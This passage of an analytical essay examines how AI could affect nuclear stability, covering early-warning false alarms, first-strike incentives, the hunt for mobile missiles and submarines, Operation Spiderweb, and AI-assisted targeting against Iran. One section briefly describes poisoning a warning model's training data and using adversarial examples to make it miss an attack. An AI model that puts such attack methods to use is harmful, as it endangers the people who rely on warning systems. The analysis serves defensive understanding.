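| 1 in 10 over a two-week crisis | 72% | 99.6% |

On these figures, better software means that an alarm during a crisis is very probably real, where before it was probably false. This is a serious argument for AI in early warning, because a crisis is when a leader would most need to know whether an alarm is real.

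However, the table may overstate the improved system's reliability, because false alarms may become more frequent in a crisis. Both sides move forces, hold exercises and test equipment, which creates more activity that could be mistaken for an attack. If false alarms became ten times as frequent under the present system, the 20% in the table would fall to about 2.5%.

Leaders also have to guess the chance of an attack, and when they are frightened they may guess too high, a mistake that better sensors would not correct. A president who believes the chance is 1 in 10 when it is really 1 in 100 would treat an alarm from the present system as 72% likely to be real, when the right figure is about 20%.

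### Trading time for accuracy

A warning team can collect more evidence by waiting. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that determines how long to wait for a given level of confidence. Each new reading raises a running score if it fits an attack better than a harmless event, and lowers the score if it fits a harmless event better. The team keeps collecting readings until the score reaches either an upper limit, at which it declares an attack, or a lower limit, at which it dismisses the alarm.

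When the attack is real, the average time to confirm it is roughly:

time = ln(1/α) / I

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, and α is the tolerated false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the test would wrongly confirm as attacks. I is the information gained per second, measured as how much one second of readings raises the score, on average, during a real attack.

For an α of 1 in 10,000 and an illustrative rate of 0.02 units of information per second, the calculation is the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2, divided by 0.02. The result is 460 seconds, or nearly eight minutes. That is about a quarter of a missile's flight time from Russia to the United States and longer than the flight time from Islamabad to New Delhi.

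In principle, AI can make warning both faster and more reliable. Suppose it doubles the rate to 0.04 units per second by getting more information from the same readings. The government can then confirm an attack in 230 seconds with the same false-alarm rate, or keep the full 460 seconds and reduce α to 1 in 100 million. Taking about 345 seconds would save nearly two minutes and still reduce α to 1 in a million.

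The choice between these options matters because the base rate of real attacks is low. If such a test were applied to 78 possible threats a year, the number in 1979, an α of 1 in 10,000 would produce a wrongly confirmed attack about once in 130 years. If a real attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, only about 11% of confirmed attacks would be real, compared with more than 99% at an α of 1 in 100 million. A government that used all of the improvement for speed would give up this gain in reliability.

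The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. The rising Moon broke this assumption, because the Thule radar could have kept collecting echoes from it for an hour and each would have agreed with the last. If one in every 1,000 harmless events comes from a fault that affects all the readings, α can't fall below about 1 in 1,000, however long the team waits and however good its software is. With 78 possible threats a year, the team would wrongly confirm an attack about once every 13 years.

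### Where AI could help

Sensor fusion, the combining of data from different instruments into one picture, is the most direct way to gain more information per second. A faint heat signal or an uncertain radar track may be weak evidence alone, but together they can be strong evidence if they match in time and place. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Those data used to be held in separate systems, and operators can now assess threats faster.

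Fusing data from several sources can also expose contradictions between them. In 1979, officers took about a minute to notice that working satellites showed no launches while the NORAD display showed a mass attack. Software connected to both could have flagged the mismatch almost at once.

Fault detection looks promising for a similar reason. Agahi points out that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so software that recognises a failing sensor would address one of their causes. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's display at one point showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed, although nothing had exploded, and a program could reject such a contradictory report in a fraction of a second.

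A simple rule or ordinary engineering would be enough to catch that error, though. After June 1980, NORAD added a display that let it see what it was sending to the other command posts, which it could not do before. It also added software to trace each message through the system and check that it went out unchanged. Machine learning would add more where a fault develops slowly or shows up only as a subtle mismatch between many sensors. Even then, the failure of the fix on 6 June 1980 is a reason for caution about relying on it, because those engineers were trying to catch an error they had seen three days earlier.

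Fewer false alarms would also make officers less likely to ignore a real one. Defence Secretary Harold Brown raised this danger with President Carter in June 1980, after three false warnings in two weeks. Officers who have learned that alarms are nearly always false may respond slowly to a real one, and a state that fears this may doubt its ability to retaliate.

Lin stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning reorganises existing data and cannot create new facts. A better model can use more of the information in a satellite image, but not information the satellite never collected. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the 1983 alarm by putting a new group of warning satellites into a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a view free of sun glint. That gave it new evidence but cost much more than a software update.

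### Learning to recognise something that has never happened

No classifier can learn from examples of a large nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened. There are plenty of recordings of test flights, space launches and conventional missiles. American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. A model can learn from these recordings what a rocket looks like, but much less about how hundreds of missiles would look together, with decoys among them and some of the sensors under attack.

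Developers would have to fill the gap in training data with simulations, which rely on assumptions about how an enemy would attack. The model may miss an attack that doesn't fit those assumptions. A false alarm may be more worrying. The false alarm of 1979 came from a simulated attack, and a model trained on simulated attacks would probably classify such data as a real attack with high confidence.

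Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test for a real attack, because a realistic test contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond those data would recognize it as a test. But this depends on where the system gets its data. In 1979 the simulation reached NORAD's processed display, while the direct lines from the sensors showed no attack. A model that read only the processed data would have made the mistake Lin describes, but one that also read the direct lines might have caught the error faster than the officers did.

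Unfamiliar conditions are a harder problem. Nobody had planned for the Moon to set off a warning in 1960, and the reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm came from a rare alignment that may have been the first since the satellites entered service. Wright expects that other such events are so rare that they have not happened yet. Lin thinks AI is no better equipped than people to deal with these surprises, and perhaps worse, since people can sometimes guess at what lies outside their data. Petrov guessed in this way that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, but he could have been wrong, because an enemy could have opened with a small strike on the Soviet leadership.

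Testing cannot fully establish whether a model would cope with unexpected situations. To be 95% confident that a system averages no more than one serious false alarm a century, engineers would need to run it for about 300 years without seeing one. They can simulate millions of years instead, but the simulations would include only the situations their designers thought of. Any claim that AI has cut serious false alarms to one a century would therefore depend mostly on simulation.

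A model's opacity could also hide a mistake. Lin notes that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally can't interpret. In June 1980, officers could see that the data made no sense, a clue they would have missed if they had seen only a verdict and a confidence score.

### Deception and shared errors

An opponent might deliberately try to fool a warning system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes two methods. An attacker could poison the training data so that the model learns to ignore a certain pattern, or craft an adversarial example, an input with small changes chosen to make a model misread it. Such tampering could go unnoticed because large models are opaque.

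A state planning a first strike would want to cause a false negative, or at least delay and confusion. Hart and Goldwater raised this risk in 1980, when they praised the officers who had recognised the false data but asked whether they could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. A false positive would be of little use to a state that wanted to avoid retaliation, though a third party might have reasons to cause one.

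Deception also breaks the assumption behind Wald's formula. An opponent who knows how to fool a model can keep fooling it, so further readings may only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

The traditional protection against false alarms is to check satellites against radars. Few harmless events will trigger both, because satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects. In the example's ordinary year, an alarm is real 0.1% of the time. If a second sensor confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 in 10,000 false alarms, an alarm that passes both checks is real about 91% of the time, compared with 9% when the first system's false alarms were cut a hundredfold.

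This works only if the two sensors fail independently. If one model processes the data from both, an error in that model can corrupt both readings, and the second confirmation may add almost nothing. Officers would still see two sources agreeing, without knowing that the agreement came from the software.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show the value of sending warning data by separate routes. In 1980 the false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own missile warning display, because its data came by another route. Staff realized something was wrong because different command posts were seeing different things. A common picture is very useful for managing a battle, but if every post receives the same mistaken picture, staff can no longer detect the error by comparing displays.

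### When a better system earns too much trust

The danger from false alarms depends on how many there are and how likely leaders are to act on each one. If AI cuts false alarms a hundredfold, the risk falls only if leaders become less than a hundred times as likely to act on each one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces one serious false alarm a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a mistaken launch. If AI cuts the alarms to one a century but the chance that one causes a launch rises to 1 in 100, the yearly risk rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

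Leaders would have good reason to act on alarms more readily. In the crisis table, the improved system raises the share of alarms that are real from about 20% to 96%, and a leader who ignored that would be making a mistake. But about one alarm in 27 would still be false, and the system's reputation for accuracy would give the leader as much reason to trust that alarm as the other 26.

The false alarms that remained would also be the most convincing ones. Good software would filter out errors like the random numbers of June 1980 long before it filtered out something like the test data of 1979. The errors that got through would be consistent across sensors and look like an attack. If serious false alarms came once a century, most officers would never see one. The frequent errors of 1979 and 1980 taught people to check, but they also bred a complacency that worried Marshal Shulman, a senior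 State Department adviser. Frequent alarms are therefore hardly worth keeping as a safeguard.

A government could reduce this danger by keeping some direct lines from sensors to command posts that bypass the model, like those the satellites had in 1979. It could also train officers with exercises in which the model gives wrong answers with high confidence. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because automation bias could leave them merely watching a decision they are supposed to make.

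## When does a faster force push two rivals towards striking first?

Even without a false alarm, a leader might strike first purely out of fear that the rival is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen to two rational rivals who both preferred peace. His answer depends on how much each side would lose by striking second, which a faster force can raise or lower.

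### The burglar downstairs

Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but it seems that even the smallest suspicion would grow until one of them fired.

Schelling's mathematics gave a different result. He assigned each side a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. If both chances were below a threshold, neither side attacked deliberately, because each could see that the other had no reason to. If either chance was above the threshold, both sides attacked at once. In his main example, a successful surprise attack was worth half as much as peace, and the threshold was 50%.

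The spiral returns if fear itself makes the two sides more likely to strike, or if they rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that grows more afraid of an attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival sees this danger and lowers its own standard of evidence. Each reaction is sensible by itself, but together they leave both sides worse off.

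A simplified version shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose each side has a 2% chance of attacking even when it is not afraid, and each percentage point of danger it sees in the rival adds k points to its own chance. The two chances then settle at:

chance of attack = 2% / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, each side ends up with a 4% chance of attacking. If k is 0.9, the chance is 20%, and if k is 1 or more, the chances never settle. Faster forces can raise k by leaving each side less time to check its fears before reacting.

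### A threshold for striking first

A leader deciding whether to strike can compare two expected losses. Let p be the chance that the rival is about to strike, S the loss if the rival strikes first, and F the loss from striking first, including whatever retaliation follows. Waiting costs p × S on average, and striking now costs F. Striking looks better when:

p > F / S

Schelling's more general formula reduces to this one if striking costs the same whether or not the rival was about to attack.

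With F at 60 and S at 100, striking looks better only if the leader thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.6. If better tracking and faster missiles let the state destroy most of the rival's weapons, retaliation would be weaker. F might then fall to 20 and the threshold to 0.2. If the state instead uses speed to protect its own forces, S might fall to 70, which would raise the threshold to about 0.86.

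Both changes also affect the rival. The table below shows the direction of the effects, with invented numbers for two states, A and B.

| | A's losses | A's threshold | B's losses | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | F = 60, S = 100 | 0.6 | F = 60, S = 100 | 0.6 |
| A gets better at destroying B's forces | F = 20, S = 100 | 0.2 | F = 60, S = 120 | 0.5 |
| A gets better at protecting its own forces | F = 60, S = 70 | 0.86 | F = 80, S = 100 | 0.8 |

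In the second row, B's threshold falls even though B has done nothing, because B now has more to lose by waiting. B also knows that A needs less provocation to strike, which gives B a reason to raise its own estimate of p. In the third row, both states can be more patient. If S fell to F, no level of fear would justify striking first. Schelling made the same point about gunfighters, who would gain nothing by drawing first if both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim.

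Nobody can measure the model's p, F or S, and a frightened leader may get all three wrong. The model allows only two choices, but a real government can also disperse its forces, raise their alert level or contact its rival. It treats a crisis as a single decision, but a 1% daily chance of attack adds up to about 26% over 30 days, and each day of waiting also gives diplomacy another chance. It treats a 20% chance of losing 100 cities as equal to the certain loss of 20, and few leaders would think that way. It also leaves out allies, moral limits and disagreements inside a government. The model therefore can't predict when a state would strike, but it does help show whether a new system makes striking first more or less attractive.

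### Speed that protects and speed that disarms

Schelling thought that a weapon able to hurt only people was "profoundly defensive" because it gave its owner no reason to strike first, whereas weapons that target the other side's missiles and bombers create a temptation to do so. He also measured a force by how much of it would survive an attack, so 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival.

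The same distinction applies to speed. Warning that gets bombers into the air sooner, or software that finds a working route for a launch order, mainly protects the ability to retaliate and so lowers S. Software that spots missile launchers in satellite images and passes their positions to a strike force within minutes mainly lowers F.

An outsider often can't tell which of these a rival is building. A network of underwater sensors near a naval base can protect the owner's submarines or help hunt someone else's. A missile that launches within a minute can escape an incoming attack, but it can also be used to start one with little visible preparation. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes how the hunt for mobile missiles is spreading to nuclear forces and giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear deterrents. A country may want only to destroy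 conventional missiles, but its rival will see a system that can also find nuclear launchers.

Software makes this worse because the difference may be a list of targets or a setting, which satellites cannot photograph. Schelling had noticed the same problem with alert systems, where inspectors might count radars but could not see how long a commander would wait to be sure. He suggested relying on changes that the other side could observe, such as limits on one's own ability to achieve surprise. A richer state might pay to improve its rival's warning system. Not every improvement would help, though, since some could lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

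### The case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known argument that technology favours the attacker. States have traditionally protected nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many. Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons have undermined hardening, better sensors are undermining concealment, and reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

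Their strongest evidence concerns silos. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now, because of better navigation and missile guidance. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would leave about 20 intact. Two warheads per silo would leave about two intact, and three per silo would give the attacker roughly an 82% chance of destroying them all.

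That is a large change, but it assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives. Better accuracy could push a state that fears such an attack towards launching on warning, which would make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody attempted a disarming strike.

An attacker could also try to intercept the missiles that survive its first strike. The blogger pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success, and argues that AI could make much larger defences affordable. If 20 missiles survived and the United States fired two interceptors at each, about four would get through, even if the missiles carried no decoys.

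### Finding every mobile launcher

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. To disarm either country, an attacker would have to find every launcher, tell it apart from decoys and ordinary vehicles, and know where it was when the warhead arrived. Lieber and Press acknowledge that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. They think better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing have since made the task easier.

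The age of the last sighting matters as much as its accuracy. A launcher that can drive in any direction at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 220 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within nearly 2,000 square kilometres after 30. Roads and terrain would reduce these areas. Faster processing and shorter missile flights are so valuable to an attacker because they leave the launcher less time to move.

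AI could certainly help find launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Developers could train a classifier on the many public photographs of launchers, some from parades in Beijing. Winter-Levy thinks AI might shrink the area to search, and therefore the area to bombard, by orders of magnitude.

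Collecting enough images would be expensive, though. *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021) modelled the use of radar satellites to follow launchers continuously and found that it would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. The cost may fall, and AI could get more from each satellite, but a satellite would still need to have the launcher in view.

The owner of the launchers can respond cheaply. It can hang netting over roads, park under bridges or in tunnels, build decoys, and move in short bursts at times when the launchers are hard to track. In a war it could also attack the satellites. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other studies underestimate how hard it is to track the launchers because they assume that owners operate them badly. By his analysis, simple changes in how crews move would keep the missiles safe today.

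Even tracking software that recognised 99% of launchers would on average miss one in a force of a hundred, and that launcher could still destroy a city.

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, as pimpale points out, so a surprise attack might not require much tracking. The launchers become hard to find once their crews disperse them, presumably early in a crisis. If a government believed that AI could track its launchers even after they dispersed, dispersal would reassure it less, and it would have more reason to fire the missiles while it could.

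### Finding every submarine

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies mainly listen for them with passive sonar, or send out pulses of sound and wait for an echo. Nuclear-powered submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other underwater.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that an attacker would have to search for, detect, identify and then continuously track several submarines, perhaps throughout a long crisis, while the other side used jamming and decoys. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Attack submarines are the United States' most potent means of hunting Russian and Chinese missile submarines, but it had 96 of them in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need them for many other jobs.

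Advocates of AI hope that software could help find submarines by combining sonar with magnetic sensors, satellite images of faint wakes, and fleets of underwater drones. A September 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that AI could move from assisting the search to directing it, and that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable".

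The more specific recent studies, however, suggest that better detection is unlikely to threaten missile submarines soon. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. He expects that improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because software tuned to miss fewer submarines also raises more false alarms.

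A rough calculation shows how severe the trade-off is. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into blocks of 100 square kilometres, with a sensor in each. If its software wrongly reported a submarine in only 1 of every 10,000 empty blocks, each sweep would still produce about 30 false contacts, which might outnumber the real submarines. The navy would have to investigate each contact without losing track of the others.

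Ocean warming may also be making submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied. Cote (2019) notes that fears of a transparent ocean, where submarines can no longer hide, have recurred for decades, and calls the current ones unfounded "at least from a US perspective".

Lieber and Press report that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are still easier to detect than American ones, so both countries keep theirs close to home, in areas that aircraft, ships and mines can defend. Stefanick thinks new sensors will probably help the defender more in these waters, since equipment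 is easier to install and maintain near one's own coast. Keeping missile submarines in these areas also creates a risk that a conventional naval battle will threaten them.

Chinese articles have made a much bolder claim, that an AI-assisted system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, are cautious because such a system would need layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Even if the claim were true, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten submarines survived, assuming their fates were independent.

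### Disabling missiles before launch

If finding every missile is too hard, an attacker could try to stop the missiles from working. Military planners call this "left of launch" because it happens before the launch, which is to the left on a timeline. It includes hacking a missile's software, sabotaging its parts, jamming the communications that carry the order to fire, and destroying a launcher before it can shoot.

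Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to weaken an opponent's nuclear command, but also the most uncertain. AI might help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in early-warning systems or communications, but it might equally help the defender find and repair them. Even a temporary disruption could help an attacker who needed more time to hunt launchers and submarines.

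An attack on a nuclear command network would face serious obstacles. These networks are probably among the best protected in the world, with several routes that use different software and sometimes no digital technology at all. The attacker would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, risking discovery. It also couldn't test the attack on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a war, so it would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system.

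Cutting off the government may not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an instruction to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders died.

A sabotage plan is hard to test, so it could look better than it is. Suppose the attacker would lose 100 if the rival retaliated, and planners believe malware has an 80% chance of preventing retaliation. The expected loss from striking, F, is then 20. With S at 100, the threshold is 0.2. If the true chance is only 40%, F is 60 and the threshold should be 0.6. A leader who trusted the planners' estimate could strike when waiting was much safer.

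The defender faces a similar uncertainty. An official who finds foreign software in a command network may not know whether it is there to spy or to block a launch, or how much more of it there is. The discovery could make the government doubt that it could retaliate later. The attacker might lose its access with the next software update, which gives it a reason to act soon.

### How sure would an attacker have to be?

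Winter-Levy estimates that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a disarming strike would fail if a single submarine escaped. An attacker that could destroy nine submarines out of ten would still face retaliation too large for any political gain to justify. F would therefore drop sharply only when the attacker was almost certain of destroying them all, rather than falling steadily as tracking improves.

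Optimistic theorists go further and argue that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect, because even a small chance of retaliation may be enough, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Later work by Stefanick and Sanchez supports that objection.

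Lieber and Press accept that strong countries can still protect their arsenals. Their more convincing claim is that the gap between strong and weak nuclear states is widening. An attacker has far fewer targets to find in a country with a few dozen missiles and no quiet submarines. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the worry that such a country would therefore have reason to "go early and go massively" before it lost its weapons.

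The two sides also disagree about what to do. Lieber and Press think further nuclear reductions could be dangerous because they would leave fewer targets as the number of conventional weapons able to hit them grew. They argue that the ability to destroy an enemy's arsenal could deter a war or limit the damage from one. They also argue that American restraint would achieve little, because the same sensors and precision weapons are central to conventional power. On the threshold model, the ability to destroy an enemy's arsenal gives both rivals less reason to wait once a crisis begins. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), which takes the threat to mobile missiles and submarines seriously, suggests one alternative, which is to negotiate to keep retaliatory forces viable.

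A sudden technical lead is harder to rule out. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could change the prospects for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy accepts that a country might be temporarily vulnerable if its rival advanced too quickly for it to respond. But even with new software, an attacker would still need sensors in the right places and enough weapons to strike every target at once, and those take years to build.

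The belief that AI can locate a rival's nuclear weapons could be dangerous well before AI can do so. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. A convincing but false claim to have such AI might have the same effect, since the state could not easily prove that its submarines were still hidden. On the attacker's side, Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president could not check that claim without attacking.

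## How can a fast conventional war turn nuclear?

A war between nuclear-armed states would probably begin with conventional weapons. It could turn nuclear if an attack on equipment used by both conventional and nuclear forces looked like preparation for a nuclear strike, if conventional attacks destroyed nuclear forces, or if automated systems on both sides reacted to each other faster than commanders could intervene. So far, AI's clearest effect has been to increase the number of targets a military can strike in a day.

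### Attacks on shared satellites and radars

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, networks, bases or missiles, so that an attack on one threatens the other. The main example in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) is American early-warning satellites. They detect nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional missiles fired at American ships and bases, and so help to shoot them down.

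Suppose China is losing a conventional war because American interceptors are stopping its missiles. Its commanders disable an American early-warning satellite so that more missiles get through. This also makes Washington less able to detect nuclear launches, and it can't tell whether China wanted that or only wanted to get its conventional missiles through.

Acton describes several pressures that could follow. American leaders might fear losing the ability to retaliate, which is ordinary crisis instability. They might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, which he calls "misinterpreted warning". Or they might not expect an immediate nuclear attack but worry that, with their sensors failing, they would soon be unable to blunt one. Acton calls the time they have left to act the "damage-limitation window".

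If China blinded a US satellite, Washington's alarm would depend on what it believes about Chinese war plans. Suppose Washington sees a 2% chance that China is about to use nuclear weapons, and thinks China would blind the satellite in 90% of such cases. If it thinks China would also do this in 30% of purely conventional wars, Bayes' rule raises the 2% to about 6%. If it thinks China would do so in only 1% of them, the chance rises to about 65%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a routine military step for one side can look like the start of a nuclear war to the other. The blinded side also has more to lose by waiting, which lowers its threshold for striking first.

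Both Washington and Moscow have said publicly that non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems could bring a nuclear response. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included them among the attacks that might justify one, and Russian doctrine has a similar clause. Even so, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argue in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts in Russia and elsewhere underestimate the danger because they assume any escalation would be deliberate.

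Ukraine provided a partial test in May 2024, when it struck Russian early-warning radars. Russia's Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned that the response could be "asymmetrical" and that Washington was underestimating how serious it might be, according to *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Pavel Podvig told Meduza, in *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025), that the United States had probably hinted to Ukraine to be careful with certain targets.

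Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to the attack on its radars. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. If the United States had carried out the same attack, Moscow would have found that possibility much harder to dismiss.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones in Operation Spiderweb. Its agents, who had prepared for about 18 months, hid the drones in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plan parked the trucks near the bases, and the cabin roofs then opened by remote control. The drones cost between $600 and $1,000 each, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

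Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. According to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, analysts at the defence intelligence company Jane's confirmed that at least 22 aircraft were heavily damaged or destroyed. Liang's figure of seven Tu-95MS bombers fits estimates of the fleet from before and after the attack. The Federation of American Scientists thought Russia had 52 in service in May 2025, and a 2026 review in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put the number at 45, as Kyrychevskyi reports in *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant*.

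AI's part in the attack is uncertain. One of the two CSIS analyses says the drones found and struck their targets independently. The other, which describes the equipment in much more detail, says people flew them over Russian mobile phone networks, with autopilot software to keep them stable. It says image recognition probably helped operators hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. Ukraine's security service spoke of AI algorithms combined with manual control, which could fit either account.

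Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and CSIS, writing within days of the attack, saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture. President Putin told President Trump that he would "have to respond" (Axios, *Putin tells Trump he'll hit Ukraine back for surprise drone attack*, 2025). But in his public remarks the same day, he did not mention the bombers and spoke instead about bridge bombings that he blamed on Kyiv. When reporters asked what the response would be, his spokesman said only that it would come "as and when our military deems it appropriate" (The Moscow Times, 2025).

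On 6 June, Russia hit Kyiv with a large conventional drone and missile attack. It is unclear how much was retaliation, because Russia had already launched a record 472 drones at Ukraine the night before Spiderweb. Russia also began operating some of its Tu-160 bombers from Ukrainka, a base farther from towns and main roads, according to Militarnyi's *Only One-Third of Russia's Tu-160M Fleet Used in Strikes Against Ukraine*.

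Analysts disagree about whether the attack on Russian bombers met Russia's stated conditions for nuclear use. CSIS thinks it did, citing a clause on attacks against critical facilities whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Podvig disagrees because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation, which depends on land-based missiles and submarines. His reading fits the clause better, since bombers carry only 586 of Russia's roughly 2,832 strategic warheads by CSIS's figures, and most of the bombers survived.

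Russia had also spent years using its bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Syria and Ukraine. Starchak (2025) argues in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that this had made the bombers legitimate targets in a conventional war. Podvig noticed that Ukraine seemed to have chosen bombers that were taking part in the attacks on it and avoided the Tu-160s. This restraint may have been partly luck. Liang notes that Ukraine claimed to have attacked Tu-160s too, and one truck reportedly caught fire before it reached Ukrainka.

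Spiderweb therefore shows that a nuclear-armed state can lose some nuclear-capable aircraft without escalating. It is much weaker evidence of how Russia would respond to an attack on the forces it would need for retaliation. Starchak warns that similar operations could reach submarines in port or missile launchers whose positions are known. In a war with the United States, Moscow would also have to consider whether the drones were preparing the way for a larger attack. He also sees a slower danger, that Russia might make up for the losses by building other nuclear weapons while nobody is verifying its arsenal.

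### How AI sped up targeting in Iran

The US-Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the clearest case so far of AI changing the pace of a conventional war. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon put the number for the first weeks at 13,000, according to 72news.ru's summary of an article in The Atlantic (2026).

The main software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and commanders use it to choose targets and coordinate strikes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven classified targets, recommended weapons and produced hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. The article also reports that Maven used Claude,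 a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for the strikes.

In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against the aims of an operation. Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times. This is the best account of the time saved, and it comes from officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation, who spoke anonymously.

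This describes only one stage of the process. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders still had roles, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when. No published data show how long a person spent on each target. If 20 reviewers had split 1,000 targets among them and worked for 24 hours without a break, one person could have spent about 29 minutes on each target.

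Military Times also cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. That error rate would be a serious weakness in a system that searched for targets by itself, but it matters less for a building already in the military's database, where the risk is an outdated entry.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the dead included at least 123 children.

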